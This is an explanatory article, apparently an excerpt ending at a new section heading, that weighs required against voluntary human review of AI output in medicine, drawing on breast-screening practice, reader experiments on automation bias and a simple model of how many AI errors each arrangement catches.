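# Required versus voluntary human review of AI output: the evidence from medicine

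## What required and voluntary review are, and how each catches errors

In breast screening, required review means that a radiologist must read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), whatever an AI program found. Under voluntary review, the radiologist decides which of the mammograms the program marked as normal to check, so some may go unread. If the program misses a cancer, either kind of review could catch it, and it is not obvious which is more likely to. Required review guarantees that someone looks at the image, but a radiologist who chooses to look has a reason for doing so and may look harder.

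*Required review* is a human check that a law, protocol or accreditation rule demands for every case in a defined class. *Voluntary checking* is a human check that happens only when the professional decides a case needs one. Health services used both long before AI. Two people read each mammogram in many European screening programmes, and in some hospitals a second nurse recalculates a drug dose. Doctors also ask a colleague for an opinion when something bothers them, though no rule requires it. Hospitals, regulators and accreditors now have to choose between the two, or mix them, for AI output.

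Required review can catch errors only in the cases the rule covers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian proposal in which an AI reads every scan first and a radiologist reads only those it scores as high-risk. In a retrospective test on 30,724 examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. A hospital could require a radiologist to read every high-risk scan, and the woman in the opening case would still get no second look, because the rule doesn't cover normal results like hers.

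### From reading to recall

Much of the evidence on review comes from breast screening. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, one after the other. A reader is a radiologist or another specially trained professional, such as an advanced radiographer. Each should read at least 5,000 cases a year, according to *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024), which covers the national programme. Each reader recommends either returning the woman to routine screening or recalling her for further tests. Most recalled women do not have cancer. If the two readers disagree, the service uses *arbitration*, in which a third reader decides or a small group looks at the images together.

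If every woman whom either reader flags were recalled, every healthy woman flagged by mistake would come back for tests. The guideline text of the European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer gives this as the reason for adding arbitration or a consensus discussion. Arbitrators mostly see cases that somebody has already flagged, so, according to the English guidance, they can reduce unnecessary recalls but cannot make the screening more sensitive.

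Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader clears. Neither number means much without the other, because a reader who recalled everybody for more tests would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1.1 million English women. The screening services recalled about 41 of every 1,000 women, and further tests found cancer in about nine of the 41 and no cancer in the other 32. That puts specificity near 97%.

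Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody knows at the time which cancers the readers missed. Programmes have to wait and count *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due, normally three years later in England. According to *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024), the English programme finds about nine cancers per 1,000 women at screening, and about three more per 1,000 appear in the interval. That would make sensitivity 75%. But about 80% of the women with interval cancers had nothing visible on the earlier mammogram, another 13% had changes too subtle for most readers, and only 7% had a cancer that most readers would have caught. Excluding the cancers that weren't visible raises the estimate to about 94%. Interval cancers are therefore useful for detecting problems in a whole programme,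 but they are at best a rough guide to how many mistakes its readers made.

### Four things a rule may fix

Many rules that require a human check specify only that it must happen. A rule can also require the check to be *blinded*, so that the second person works without seeing the earlier judgement. It can require somebody to record the result, and it can require that a disagreement between the checker and the AI change how the case is handled.

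The English screening rules go further than that but still allow quite different practices. Double reading is mandatory, and readers should enter their findings in the national computer system as they work. Each service can choose whether to blind the second reader, and even with blinding, the paperwork may reveal the first reader's opinion. Services have to arbitrate, but each sets its own policy on which cases qualify. In Cooper and colleagues' data, the second reader was blinded for only 34% of the women. European guidance once recommended blinding, but the version current when Cooper and colleagues wrote no longer did so outside research.

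Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to approve every AI reading. If the rule requires only this formal approval, or *sign-off*, the doctor complies whether they study the image carefully or just click once. Blinding the doctor to the AI's reading would force them to form their own opinion first. Recording that opinion would let somebody compare it with the AI's later.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) argues that a review gate which cannot change what happens next "records assent and nothing more". Jarmak is writing about software, where people approve changes that AI programs propose, and this is a design principle, not a measured result. But it also applies to medicine. If a radiologist's objection is only logged while the AI's result still goes to the patient, the review doesn't protect the patient.

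### How many errors each arrangement catches

A little arithmetic makes the comparison definite. Suppose that the AI makes E errors in a batch of cases. Let d be the *detection rate on review*: the chance that a reviewer who checks a case containing an error notices the error. People may be better or worse at this when a rule makes them do it, so write d_r for required review and d_v for voluntary checking. Under required review somebody checks every case, and the number of errors caught is

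E × d_r

Under voluntary checking people see only some of the errors. Let s be the share of the errors that lies among the cases they choose to check. The number caught is then

E × s × d_v

Required review catches more errors than voluntary review when d_r is greater than s × d_v. Since s cannot be more than 1, required review catches at least as many errors if the detection rates are the same. It catches fewer only if people notice a good deal less when they have to check than when they choose to.

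The detection rate d is the chance that a reader notices an error given that the AI has already made one. It will be lower than the reader's sensitivity on cancers in general if people tend to miss the same cancers that the AI misses, as two human readers sometimes do. The share of errors that get checked, s, can also differ from *coverage*, the share of cases that get checked. Someone who checks 20% of the cases at random will check about 20% of the errors. Someone who is good at picking out suspect cases might check 60% of the errors with the same amount of reading, and someone who follows misleading cues might check hardly any.

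Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which screening readers examined cancers that an AI had missed. Their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with its output in view, so d is 0.71 for a blinded reader and 0.39 for one who sees the output. Suppose also that voluntary checkers choose 2,000 cases and read them as well as a blinded reader would.

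| Arrangement | Cases read | Errors among them | d | Errors caught | Caught per 1,000 reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required, reader sees the AI's output | 10,000 | 100 | 0.39 | 39 | 3.9 |
| Required, blinded reader | 10,000 | 100 | 0.71 | 71 | 7.1 |
| Voluntary, cases chosen at random | 2,000 | 20 | 0.71 | 14 | 7.1 |
| Voluntary, choice takes in 60% of the errors | 2,000 | 60 | 0.71 | 43 | 21.3 |

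The blinded rule catches by far the most errors. The unblinded rule catches slightly fewer than well-chosen voluntary checks and requires five times as many reads. Those two catch the same number when s = 0.39 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.55, so voluntary checkers do better than the unblinded rule if the cases they choose include more than 55% of the errors. They can't catch more than the blinded rule does, but they can do much less reading. Going from 2,000 well-chosen reads to 10,000 blinded ones catches 28 more errors for 8,000 more reads, or between three and four per 1,000. Whether that is a good use of radiologists' time depends on how much a missed case harms the patient and on what the radiologists would otherwise be doing.

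The formula is only arithmetic, but the detection rates used in it are less certain. Both rates come from ten readers and 60 cases, of which 40 were cancers and 14 were cancers that the AI had missed, a mixture that no screening clinic sees. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full paper, calls the study a pilot. The two rates also differ because of what the readers could see, and the study did not vary whether they had to read.

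Everything else in the table is invented for illustration, and 100 errors is far too many for real screening. At the English rates, 10,000 women have only about 120 cancers, counting both screen-detected and interval cancers. A program that missed 2.7% of screen-detected cancers, the Norwegian figure, would miss two or three in the same group. The number of errors caught would shrink in proportion, so the ranking of the four rows would stay the same, but the blinded reader would catch one or two errors instead of 71 for the same 10,000 reads.

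The voluntary rows also assume, generously, that the AI's verdict does not lower d_v. A radiologist who picks cases from an AI's worklist will often have seen that verdict before opening the image. If this lowers d_v to 0.39 as well, the 2,000 well-chosen cases yield 23 errors instead of 43, and even the unblinded rule catches more. The model also leaves out false alarms, though every extra read is another chance to recall a healthy woman.

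### Why detection may fall under a rule

The case for voluntary checking depends on d_r being lower than d_v. It might well be, because people who are required to check must review many cases in little time, when errors are rare and somebody or something else has already taken responsibility.

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it rarely appears. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for a target and varied how often it was present. They missed 7% of targets when it appeared half the time, 16% when it appeared 10% of the time and 30% when it appeared 1% of the time.

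Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in experts at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists there missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible enough to detect. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the test session also differed from clinical work in other ways. But the false alarm rate was no higher in the clinic (20% against 27%, a difference that could be chance), which fits their explanation that people who expect to find nothing want stronger evidence before they call something abnormal,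 and stop searching sooner.

The errors there were people's own, but the result is relevant to any rule that requires a person to review every AI output. In the worked example, the required reader sees one error in 100 cases, while the skilled voluntary checker sees three. Because errors are this rare, both d_r and d_v should be lower than the figures in the table, which come from a test set full of cancers, and d_r should fall a little further than d_v. If both fell by the same proportion, the break-even s would stay at 0.55, since it depends only on their ratio. People may also check less carefully when a machine is reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on how readily people relax around automation, cites research in which people monitored a system less well when it was highly reliable. So as an AI improves and makes fewer errors, people may catch a smaller share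 of them.

People who share responsibility for a check are seldom fully independent, because each knows that somebody else has looked or will look. They may be prone to *social loafing*, psychologists' term for putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone. If checkers were fully independent, adding a second would help a great deal. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calculates that two independent people who each find 70% of faults would together find 91%, because both would miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

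Cymek ran two experiments to test whether double checks lead to loafing. Volunteers searched images for a rare letter, a stand-in for a tumour on a mammogram, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. Second inspectors showed no sign of loafing when they could not see the first inspector's marks. When they could see marks, which came from a script imitating a very reliable partner, they spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly more than second inspectors. The second look still helped, as a pair found 6.1 of nine targets in the last batch of images, while one person alone found 3.2.

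Those volunteers followed another person, or thought they did, but in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) some participants followed a robot. Forty-two students inspected images of circuit boards for defects, some alone and some after a robot had apparently inspected the boards and marked the defects it found. The robot's marks were right for three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. The students who followed it found 3.3 of the five on average, while those who worked alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their own effort as high, so the students who followed the robot looked at nearly everything but checked it less well. The experiment is closer to medical AI because the errors were a machine's, but it didn't compare required with voluntary review, since every student had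 to inspect every board.

These figures change the model's result. Finding 3.3 of five defects makes d 0.66, and finding 4.2 makes it 0.84, so the break-even s rises to 0.79. Voluntary checkers whose choice took in 60% of the errors would now catch 50, against 66 under required review. Voluntary checking's narrow win in the table depends on the very large drop in detection that Taib and colleagues measured. With a smaller drop, required review catches more errors even without blinding.

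The most obvious pressure is time. In the eye-tracking experiment, AuntMinnie reports, the median reading time was 25 seconds for a case on which the AI had placed no marks. At that pace, 10,000 reads take about 69 hours. The same 69 hours would allow just over two minutes per case for 2,000 chosen cases. If a hospital requires review without adding staff, the existing staff may skip checks because they lack the time. Cymek cites interview studies in health care that describe staff skipping double checks of drug doses, as well as feeling less individual responsibility and tending to defer to authority. If a rule requires a check on every case but staff manage only 80%, leaving out cases at random, the blinded reader would catch 57 errors instead of 71.

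### Why voluntary checkers may pick the wrong cases

Voluntary checking has its own weak point, which is that the radiologist needs some cue that a result may be wrong, such as an odd patch on the image, a symptom in the patient's notes, or a borderline score. An AI error can occur without any of these. In an interview for *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?* (Hall, 2026), the Harvard breast radiologist Manisha Bahl pointed out that standard mammography software gives a score for how likely cancer is, but no information about how far to trust that score. A cancer that the program wrongly scores as very unlikely looks, on the worklist, just like the thousands of healthy cases around it.

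Choosing cases by the AI's own suspicion score can do worse than choosing at random. If checkers read the 2,000 cases with the highest scores, they miss every cancer that the program scored low, so s is zero for those errors. A random 2,000 would include about a fifth of them. The Norwegian triage proposal has the same problem, because the missed 2.7% consists of cancers that the AI scored too low to send to anyone.

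Bahl and colleagues have tried to give radiologists a better cue with software that sorts the AI's results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone, where it suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment. Hall reports a mean sensitivity above 90% with this guidance, compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% for unassisted reading, and no significant difference in specificity. Bahl wants larger reader studies and tests in more varied populations. In the model, such a tool could raise s, provided that the results it marks as uncertain are the ones the AI gets wrong. Errors it marks as "reliable" would be as hard to notice as before, and may be harder, because the label encourages radiologists to trust them.

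### Why agreement does not show that anyone checked

A hospital that requires review can learn very little about whether it works from how often reviewers agree with the AI, though that is the easiest figure to collect. When nearly every case is normal, people agree nearly all the time without trying. In the worked example, a doctor who approved all 10,000 results without opening an image would agree with the AI every time and be right 9,900 times. Jarmak makes the same point about automated graders of software, noting that two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time.

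Real readers show a milder version of this. In Cooper and colleagues' data, among women whom the first reader wanted to recall, blinded second readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases, compared with 33.0% for second readers who could see the first opinion. Across all women, the rates were 3.57% and 3.37%. The overall rates are a poor measure of blinding's effect because each reader recalled only about 5% of women, and two people who each recalled 5% at random would already agree about 90% of the time.

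Some workflows stop checking once the AI and a human reader agree. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review article, describes a design in which the AI counts as the second reader if it agrees with the first reader, and a second person reads the mammogram only if they disagree. In a simulation, this removed up to 87% of second human readings without worsening screening results. The design can work only if the first reader judges the mammogram independently. If that reader has already seen the AI's output and followed it, their agreement provides no additional check, and no second person will read the mammogram.

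A rise in agreement over time is just as hard to interpret. The AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Jarmak warns that reviewers with a long queue may approve familiar items quickly. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing where the errors are. In screening, that information comes from interval cancers, up to three years late. *Planted errors*, known mistakes inserted into the work to measure whether reviewers notice them, provide it much sooner. Evans and colleagues, who planted mammograms, suggested that hospitals could turn the method into a routine audit. They had found it laborious because each planted mammogram needed a fictitious patient, a matching history and a block to keep it out of the official reports.

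## Reader experiments: what people do when the AI is wrong

Several experiments have measured the detection rate on review directly, by showing clinicians AI output that contains errors, either the AI's own or planted by the researchers, and counting how often the clinicians notice. The clinicians usually have to judge every case, so these experiments measure how well people check more than which cases they would choose to check.

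### Missed cancers and false alarms

The drop in sensitivity from 71% to 39% in the worked example comes from an eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, published in full in *Radiology* in July 2026. The ten readers worked for the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They first judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with a commercial program that marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. Taib and colleagues had picked cases that the program would often get wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms about 14 of the 20 healthy women.

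The drop was on the cancers that the program missed. Readers did better with AI on the program's false alarms, where specificity rose from 21% to 39%. One of these mammograms, which AuntMinnie reproduces, may help explain the improvement. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI. When they later read it with AI, only two did, although the program had marked three areas. The program gave those areas scores of only 35, 35 and 10, which may have reassured the other readers.

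The order of the readings could also explain both results. Every reader worked without AI first and with it second, so anything else that changed over the six weeks would look like an effect of the AI. If the readers had simply become less willing to recall women, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, which is what happened. An older experiment makes it unlikely that this is the full explanation. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes how Alberdi and colleagues gave mammograms to two separate groups, one with marks from an earlier generation of detection software and one without. Readers with the software recognised 21% of the cancers it had missed, while readers without it recognised 46%.

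The eye-tracking cameras counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues' view that the readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and so left lesions undetected. But over 25 seconds, the median reading time for a case with no marks, readers would make 11 fixations instead of nearly 12, which hardly seems enough to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and decided it was nothing, much as the students who followed a robot inspected almost the whole circuit board and still missed defects.

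Fixations also shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie attributes this to the missed cancers, but Taib and colleagues attribute it in their abstract to the false alarms, where they think readers dismissed the marks quickly. Readers still took longer on cases with more marks, with a median of 34 seconds for those with four or more.

Letting an AI direct a reader's attention often helps. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes another eye-tracking study, in which Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate overall with AI, and they spent longer on the areas that contained real lesions. Gommers thought that low AI scores probably reassured them and helped them move quickly through normal cases. This saves time when the score is right, but it also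 means moving quickly past a cancer when the score is wrong.

Taib and colleagues' program was wrong on 28 of 60 cases, far more often than any clinic would tolerate, and their readers had little experience with AI. It isn't clear which way this biases the result. Readers who notice frequent mistakes might trust the program less, in which case the drop in a clinic could be larger. Hall quotes Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna who wrote an editorial on the study, warning that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

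### How much experience helps

Taib and colleagues' readers were all fairly experienced. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists at three levels of experience. The 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and were shown a suggested grade for each that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was always right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but was wrong for 12 of the next 40.

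| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows how often radiologists who could see the AI's answer caught its errors. The rate more than doubles with experience, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the AI was wrong. The gap between the two columns is harder to interpret because the radiologists always saw a suggestion. Correct suggestions presumably raised their accuracy, so the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but cautions against applying the figures to practice, because the AI was simulated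 and a large share of its suggestions, 12 in 40, were wrong.

Experience may protect people better against false alarms than against missed findings. Dratsch and colleagues found that AI suggestions of grades that were too high swayed inexperienced radiologists much more than very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern among nine readers who checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

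This fits Taib and colleagues' results, in which experienced readers handled the AI's false alarms well but its missed cancers badly. An expert can examine the spot marked by a false alarm and dismiss it, but when the AI misses a cancer, there is no marked spot to examine. However, in Bernstein and colleagues' own experiment, radiologists with up to 14 years' experience readily followed false alarms, so experience did not help everybody.

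### Keeping the AI's answer on file

Bernstein and colleagues came close to testing an institutional rule when they examined whether radiologists would follow an AI more readily if its answer stayed in the patient's record, where a lawyer might later find it.

Six radiologists each read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologist said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In the first session they had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image and the experimenter read the result aloud. The results supposedly came from a different AI program each time, but the researchers had made them up and used the same ones in all three sessions. The researchers labelled four of the cancers normal and eight of the healthy patients abnormal, and gave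 the right result for the other 78 X-rays.

Only the instructions and the display changed between sessions. In one session the experimenter told the radiologists that the AI's results would be kept on file, and in another that they would be deleted. The order of these two sessions varied between radiologists. In the last session the radiologists were again told that the results would be kept, and a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the AI classified an X-ray as abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues analysed data from five of the six radiologists, because the sixth had guessed that the study was about his or her own behaviour and hadn't noticed the instructions about saving the results.

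| Session | Cancers missed, where the AI said "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT, where the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Showing the radiologists an AI result had by far the largest effect. They missed almost none of these four cancers when reading alone, but missed between a fifth and a third when the AI had called the cancers normal. Keeping the result on file made both kinds of error slightly more common. False alarms rose from 80.5% to 86.0%, which was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the increase in missed cancers was not (p = 0.13). With five radiologists reading four cancers and eight healthy patients, each session had only 20 readings of cancers and 40 of healthy patients, so each difference amounts to one or two readings.

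Bernstein and colleagues suggest that when an AI's answer is on record, agreeing with it looks like the safe option legally. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so the effect might be larger in a hospital, though that is a guess. Hospitals couldn't avoid the effect by deleting the AI's results without losing the ability to audit it. The boxes also seemed to help. Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04) in the session with boxes, even though the X-rays showing these cancers had no box on them. The researchers think boxes on other X-rays may have saved the radiologists effort, which they could then spend on the "normal" cases. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

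The experiment varied a rule about records but not the review requirement, so every radiologist had to read every X-ray in all four sessions.

### Heatmaps and other explanations

Showing people what an AI's answer is based on might help them notice when it is wrong, instead of following it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. It tested heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of the image most influenced the AI. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps, in sessions at least a month apart. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggested grades by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

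The radiologists followed the altered grade in about 35% of these cases with ordinary AI and about 17.5% with heatmaps. The rate fell most among the least experienced, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the AI's grade came first. Accuracy on the unaltered cases was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, so the radiologists weren't just becoming suspicious of every AI grade.

This result is encouraging, but an earlier experiment found no clear benefit from explanations. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a systematically biased AI. The clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% with explanations added, a difference that could be chance. The Milan result is also limited evidence for requiring heatmaps, because it comes from six readers at one centre. They saw the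 heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, so familiarity may have contributed to their improvement.

### Doctors and language models

Doctors increasingly get written advice from *large language models*, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's recommendations, and they also had their usual references. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

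Doctors who received error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice in three of six cases scored 73.3%. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second did so in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of flawed advice because they include the second group's three error-free cases. If that group did as well as the first on those cases, it scored about 62% on the three with flawed advice.

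The researchers call this "voluntary deference". The doctors chose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial isn't quite a test of voluntary checking, because the choice was about consulting the AI and no group was required to verify its output. It does show that leaving use of the AI to trained doctors' judgement is not enough to protect them from its errors.

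Primary-care doctors who must approve AI-drafted replies to patients are doing something closer to required review. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues with 20 such doctors. Each handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors, and could edit the drafts before sending them. On average, the doctors left two-thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected, and only one doctor fixed all four. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 doctors, so the poor average wasn't due to a single hard case. Yet 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy.

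Every faulty draft went to a doctor, but the doctors caught only about a third of them. They could correct each draft but didn't have to compare it with anything. Since they didn't also write replies from scratch, the experiment can't show how many of the errors they would have made themselves.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, required a more demanding check. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer and the sources it cited. They had to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer, and they could change their own answer. The AI helped overall, with accuracy rising from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

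In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). Doctors who thought that none of the AI's cited sources supported its answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought that at least one did. This doesn't prove that the citations persuaded them, because doctors who were already convinced by the AI's answer may have been more likely to see support for it in the sources. Either way, requiring the doctors to inspect the evidence did not make them judge it reliably.

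People checking other kinds of AI work have the same trouble. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people deciding whether a web-browsing AI program had answered a question correctly. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the AI's assumptions helped 12 participants find errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than with the old display. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the AI had followed a reasonable process.

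A warning about a particular case may work better than a general explanation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases and optional ChatGPT advice, half of it flawed. Some of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on tests and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they got both aids, the trial doesn't show which one helped. If the traffic light did, such a warning could also help people who review AI output voluntarily to choose the right cases to check.

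### Telling people that they must check

None of these clinical experiments compared people told they must check the AI with people told they may. The closest test is about 25 years old and was not medical. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments on how people use automated aids. In the relevant one, 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs. They kept a target centred with a joystick, watched some gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain things happened. An automated aid signalled when to press.

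The aid was usually right, but over four flights it gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The students could therefore check the aid by glancing at another part of the same screen, whereas radiologists have no source that is certain to be right.

Skitka gave one group of students the usual training, in which they were told that they *could* verify the aid's instructions. She told a second group that they *must* verify every one. A third group got the same order, along with an explanation of how people come to miss events or follow bad instructions when they rely on automation.

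| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 | 36% |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 45% |
| Must verify, and learned about typical errors | 2.59 | 57% |

The difference between the "could" and "must" groups was not statistically significant. Students who also learned about the typical errors did better than both other groups. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference. Nothing Skitka tried reduced the number of unannounced events the students missed, which averaged 1.85 of six. These events were not hard to spot. In a companion experiment with eight flights instead of four, students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of six, while those with it missed 2.44.

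The requirement may still have helped. With about 32 individuals or pairs in each training group, and scores as spread out as Skitka reports, the true effect of "must" could be anything from a slight increase in errors to a reduction of about one and a half. But if everyone had checked as required and believed the gauges, they would have followed almost none of the aid's wrong instructions. They followed more than half, so either they often didn't look, or they looked and trusted the aid anyway.

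In terms of the catch-rate model, the rule for Skitka's "must" group covered every case, but the group still caught fewer than half of the errors. Clinicians might well take such a rule more seriously than students earning course credit, because they are responsible for patients and could lose their licences. Unlike the students, they also do the same check thousands of times.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

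Requiring clinicians to judge first should stop them from simply adopting the AI's answer, but they can still switch to it once they see it. Pesapane and colleagues tested both orders with their altered mammogram grades. When the radiologists saw the AI's grade first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they judged the mammogram first, they switched to the AI's grade in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). Chanda and colleagues' doctors, who also answered first, gave up a correct answer at about the same rate.

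*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who saw an AI's analysis before giving their own with doctors who saw it afterward. The AI was a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses with doctors. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases. The AI-first group scored 85% and the doctor-first group 82%, a difference that could be chance. Both did better than doctors using only conventional resources, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the doctor-first group.

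That isn't strong evidence against judging first. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored higher than the doctors alone, so following it was usually wise. A trial like this can't show which order protects people better when the AI is wrong.

The study did find a practical problem with asking the doctor first. Doctors in that group pasted their own assessments into the AI, which tended to shift its answers toward theirs. In a sample of cases that Everett and colleagues examined afterwards, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. If a hospital wants two independent opinions, it has to keep the doctor's answer out of the AI's input as well as hide the AI's answer from the doctor.

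A first opinion is more useful if somebody acts on it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctors' first answer was right and the AI was wrong in 48 decisions, but the doctors abandoned 17 of those correct answers when they revised them. Sending every disagreement to a third person, like arbitration in breast screening, would have brought all 48 to that person's attention, along with the 171 decisions in which the doctor was wrong and the AI was right. That makes at least 219 disagreements in 736 decisions, or 30%, though ordinary clinical cases would probably produce fewer than these exam-style questions. According to AuntMinnieEurope, Pesapane's team suggests a weaker version, in which readers record their impression before seeing the AI's result and later use the disagreements for training.

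### Making reviewers accountable

Researchers who study automation bias often recommend that users feel responsible for their decisions. Dratsch said in *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, published by the radiological society RSNA, that this can help decrease the bias, and Gommers has said much the same. Skitka's companion experiment gives the idea some support, since students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

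It may be difficult to create a feeling of accountability with a rule. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether making professional pilots accountable improved their performance in simulated flights, and found no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did perform better, but the researchers found this only when they looked through the data afterwards. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever anybody tells them.

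Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists were under some pressure too. The experimenter told them that he and a senior chest radiologist would compare their performance with their colleagues'. They still missed up to a third of the cancers that the AI labeled normal.

What people are accountable for probably matters. The "kept" instruction in that experiment also made the radiologists more accountable, because anyone reading the file could see when they had overruled the AI, and it made them slightly more likely to agree with the AI. A reviewer who expects blame for overruling a correct AI, but sympathy for following a wrong one, has a reason to agree when in doubt. A hospital could reduce that pressure by examining the errors reviewers let through as closely as the ones they introduce.

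### Using two people

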